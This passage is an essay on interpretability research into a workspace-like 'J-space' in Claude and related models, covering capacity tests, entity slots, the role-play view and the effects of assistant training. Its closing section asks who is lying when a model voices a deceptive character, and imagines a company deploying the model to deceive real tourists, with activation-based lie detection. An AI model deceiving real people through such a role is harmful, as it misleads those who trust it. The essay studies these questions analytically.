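If many contents share one stream, they should compete for room in it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it was among the lens's top 25 readings at any of the middle layers where they locate the workspace. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words so far were present at any comma, however long the list had become. Only one or two were present at any single layer.

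Lists from one category gave a very different result. After the first few animals, nearly the whole list was present in the J-space, including animals the model had not yet read. When the researchers followed eight animals with colours, the first colour pushed most of the animals out. The J-space seems to hold a topic here rather than a tally of separate words, and a new topic displaces the old one.

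Competition is only one possible explanation for this. Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens can miss concepts without a single-token name, so there may be more concepts present than the count suggests. The model may also have dropped the animals because it didn't need to keep them, since attention can retrieve them from earlier positions at any time. Interference between two tasks is better evidence of a limit. When the researchers told the model to think about two concepts at once, it could represent both at the same token, but it had more difficulty when one of the tasks was multi-step arithmetic.

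### Settling on one reading

Ignition would be a more distinctive sign of a workspace. To look for something like it, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another. Each token enters the network as a vector called an embedding. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with

(1 − α)*e*(B) + α*e*(A),

where *e*(A) and *e*(B) are the embeddings of the two countries, and raised α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the activation *h* had moved from its value for pure B, *h*(B), towards its value for pure A, *h*(A):

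share = (*h* − *h*(B)) · (*h*(A) − *h*(B)) / |*h*(A) − *h*(B)|².

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with α, so an even mixture of France and China would be represented as roughly half of each. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at some threshold value of α. The J-lens also begins to give meaningful readings at roughly that depth. When the mixture was most ambiguous, the model settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest.

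The measurement doesn't depend on the lens, so it is a useful check on where the workspace begins. But the jump occurs in the whole activation, most of which lies outside the J-space, and the J-space switched only somewhat more quickly. Settling on one reading may therefore be a general feature of the middle layers rather than a condition for entering a workspace. A spelling corrector also settles on one reading when it replaces a garbled word with the nearest real one, and it does so without broadcasting anything.

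### A shared route through the network

Contents that form a stream should also share a way to reach the rest of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that the parts of each layer that process one position at a time amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and the researchers then picked out the 1 per cent of heads that copied J-lens directions most strongly and faithfully.

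Switching off these heads disrupted the J-space much more than the text. At the worst-affected layers, only 67 per cent of the top 25 lens readings remained, compared with 86 per cent when the researchers switched off the same number of other heads. The model's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off the other heads did not reduce it. Yet the model's preferred next word changed at only 5 per cent of positions.

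This is the best evidence for a stream, because it identifies a small group of components that many J-space contents seem to depend on. Butlin and colleagues still find it inconclusive, because the researchers chose the heads by their average performance. Each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space or carry it imperfectly, and the averages could make several separate channels look like one. Butlin and colleagues would be more convinced by heads that carried nearly all of the J-space with little distortion. They also see the silent sums as evidence for a stream, because 21 has to influence the later appearance of 42, but this shows only that some contents influence others.

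Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. This matters because entering in the same way would help make the contents a stream. They also cannot tell whether the early layers lack such contents or the lens fails to detect them there. They had no principled definition to separate the workspace layers from the last few layers, which prepare the output, so they set the boundary after looking at the results.

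The claim that Claude has a workspace in the full sense has a further problem. In global workspace theory, broadcasting means sending information to every module, and the researchers have no evidence that the rest of the network consists of modules. It may contain many overlapping circuits of different sizes. Butlin and colleagues don't object to the name "global workspace", but they think what Anthropic found differs from what the theory traditionally describes.

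### A more favourable reading

Dehaene and Naccache call the result a landmark and are much more willing to see the J-space as a counterpart of the brain's workspace. They are especially impressed by the division between flexible and automatic processing. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French but continued it in Spanish.

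They also proposed a test like the one Persaud and Cowey gave a patient with blindsight. Claude read a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country the description suggested or a different one. Ablating the J-lens direction for "France" in the earlier workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when Claude had to name a different country, it wrongly answered France about five times as often. The patient made a similar error. Claude seems to need the J-space representation to override an automatic answer, a job the theory assigns to the workspace.

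Dehaene and Naccache list several differences too. They expect the brain's workspace to rely on dedicated neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model. Brain activity circulates and continues without input, but a transformer sends information through its layers once per token and can extend a line of thought only by producing more tokens. Claude also has no body, and a conversation doesn't change its weights, so they doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time.

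These differences bear on separate questions. The travel assistant's plan and answer can draw on shared contents whether or not it has a body, and however its units are wired. But its lack of lasting memory matters a great deal to whether the thinker that planned Tuesday's visit is still there when the user returns next week. Butlin and colleagues raise a similar uncertainty about experience. If a model is conscious at all, each pass through its layers might be conscious separately, or a whole conversation might form one stream of experience.

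### Two characters in one vector

There are also different kinds of access, which complicates even the modest claim that there is a privileged set of representations. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, keeps track of several people. They gave it lists of eight characters, with four sentences about each that implied a trait such as bravery or patience. They then trained a probe made of several classifiers, which learned which classifier to use for each character.

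When Bob's description followed Alice's, the activations at Bob's tokens carried information about both characters. The model represented the current character's trait in one format, the "current-entity slot", and the previous character's trait in another, the "prior-entity slot". The two formats used largely unrelated directions, so a probe for "Bob is brave" would be little use for finding "the person before Bob is brave" in the same vector.

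To learn what the model used each slot for, Bogdan and Lindsey used shorter lists, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They replaced the activations at Bob's tokens with those from a list where someone else preceded him. This made the model more likely to give a different answer when asked who came after Alice. Altering what the prior-entity slot held about Alice's trait could also make the model more likely to say that she and Bob had opposite traits. But replacing activations at Bob's tokens had virtually no effect on whether the model said anyone in the list was tall, or on whom it named as tall, because it relied on Alice's own tokens for those questions.

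So the model can use the same fact about Alice to answer questions when it is in one slot, but only to make comparisons when it is in the other. By Stich's standards, the copy in the prior-entity slot looks subdoxastic, although the model does use it. If the J-space is a shared whiteboard, the model evidently also has information that only some of its parts can use.

Newer models may have fewer restrictions of this kind. Understanding "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" is easier if a model connects "food" with both people at once. When the text then reversed their roles for drinks, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who did what, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were usually right.

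Bogdan and Lindsey also had the user and the assistant take turns describing people, including themselves in some conversations. The same two slots appeared, and neither speaker had a slot of its own. In this model, at least, the model represents what the assistant says about itself in the same format as descriptions of other characters.

### Role-play all the way down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the assistant is a character. A base model, which has had only pre-training, continues text in ways its training data make likely. If the text begins as a conversation with a helpful assistant, the model produces what such an assistant would probably say. They call the model and the machinery that runs it a simulator, and the characters it produces simulacra. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, though a simulacrum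 can appear to have them. They describe a chatbot as "role-play all the way down" because there is no true voice behind the characters.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who has thought of an object sticks to it, but they say a model makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones and names an object only at the end. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. This is good evidence against a hidden choice, because regenerating the reply doesn't change the activations for the earlier text. If those activations already encoded the choice of a teapot, the model should say "teapot" each time.

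On this view, a model can neither make an honest mistake nor deliberately deceive anyone. Suppose a model whose training data end before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues say that the model is playing the part of a knowledgeable person in 2018, even though it resembles someone who sincerely believes the claim.

The twenty questions example applies to models that don't choose an object, and researchers can now check whether a particular model does. If the lens showed "teapot" at the start of the game, and swapping it for "ladder" changed the model's later answers, the model would have made a choice and kept to it. A model that made no such choice could still have settled beliefs about other things, just as someone improvising a story knows what day it is.

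The Darwin experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues also suggest that the characters don't account for all of the network's representations, because something that distinguishes true claims from false ones seemed to remain when a prompt changed the character. Shanahan and colleagues could reply that this is a resource for playing characters, like an actor's general knowledge, and not a belief. But an actor's general knowledge consists of beliefs, so they would need another reason to deny that the network has beliefs.

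### What training as an assistant adds

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, but developers train the models people use much further. Gurnee and colleagues compared a trained Claude model with its own base model. In one prompt, a user says he has taken some Tylenol and his pain is gone. At 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, the trained model's lens readings at the word "is" included "unsafe" and "dangerous". At 1,000 milligrams, a standard dose, they included "safe". The base model's readings were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

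The researchers found the same pattern in nine messages from users who mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help. Both models wrote sympathetic replies, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the trained model's readings while it was still processing the message. One explanation is that the Assistant's point of view has spread to text in which somebody else is speaking. A more modest explanation is that a base model has to predict the user's next word, while a trained model no longer needs to and can start preparing its reply. Preparing early would produce the same readings even if the trained model had no point of view.

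This explanation works less well for readings that never appear in the reply. For example, the lens showed "fictional" and "disclaimer" before role-played replies, but neither word ever ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. In another test, researchers wrote the start of the trained model's reply so that it chose an option the model had earlier rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. The lens then showed a strong "BUT", yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases. When the opening instead contained a factual error, the model usually corrected it or stopped.

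The two models differed most when the researchers told them not to think about something while copying a sentence. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial with both models, but the words alongside it were different.

| Lens reading while trying not to think of something | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |
| "Damn" | 30% | 82% |

Neither reading appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. But both models almost always failed to suppress the concept, so there were too few successes to tell whether the words depend on the failure or only on the instruction.

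The comparisons suggest that the Assistant differs from a role like Darwin, because its assessments seem to continue while the user or another character is speaking. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a base model has a workspace without a self, and that later training gives the workspace the Assistant's perspective. This doesn't show that the Assistant is the network, since a role reinforced by enough training could also persist while other characters speak. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models represented the Assistant with much the same machinery as other characters. Those models used the same directions for an emotion whoever was supposed to be feeling it, so an active "afraid" direction isn't enough to tell us who is afraid.

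### Who is lying?

Suppose a user asks the travel assistant for a short story about a crooked guide called Aldo. Aldo knows the museum is closed on Mondays but tells a tourist it is open so he can sell her a taxi ride. While the model writes his line, the J-lens shows "closed" and "lie".

If the thinker is Aldo, he believes that the museum is closed, and he is lying. If it is the Assistant, "closed" is part of its understanding of the plot, and it is not lying, just as an author isn't when writing a liar's dialogue. The Assistant may also have a belief about the real museum, but Aldo's line isn't evidence of what it is. If the only candidate is the network, then on the role-play view there is no belief or lie, only a likely continuation of a story about a liar. A lie detector that responded to these activations would correctly identify Aldo's lie, but it would be wrong to classify the Assistant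 as lying.

The verdict changes again if a company tells the model to be Aldo and lets it send messages to real tourists. Shanahan and colleagues would still say that the network has no intention to deceive, though they admit that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once the role has real effects. But if the Assistant persists behind Aldo, as "fictional" and "disclaimer" suggest, then it may be deceiving the tourists through him, just as someone who phones a pensioner posing as a bank clerk is responsible for the clerk's lies.

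To find out whose belief a representation is, researchers could give Aldo and the Assistant different beliefs. Suppose Aldo has outdated information and sincerely thinks the museum is open, but a notice earlier in the conversation says it is closed. The lens might show both "open" and "closed" without indicating who believes which. The researchers could look for a separate representation of each belief and change them one at a time. If a change affects what Aldo says in the next scene but not the day the Assistant recommends to the user, the representation was of Aldo's belief. If it changes the recommended day but not Aldo's lines, the belief is more likely the Assistant's. If every change affects both, the model isn't representing the two beliefs separately.
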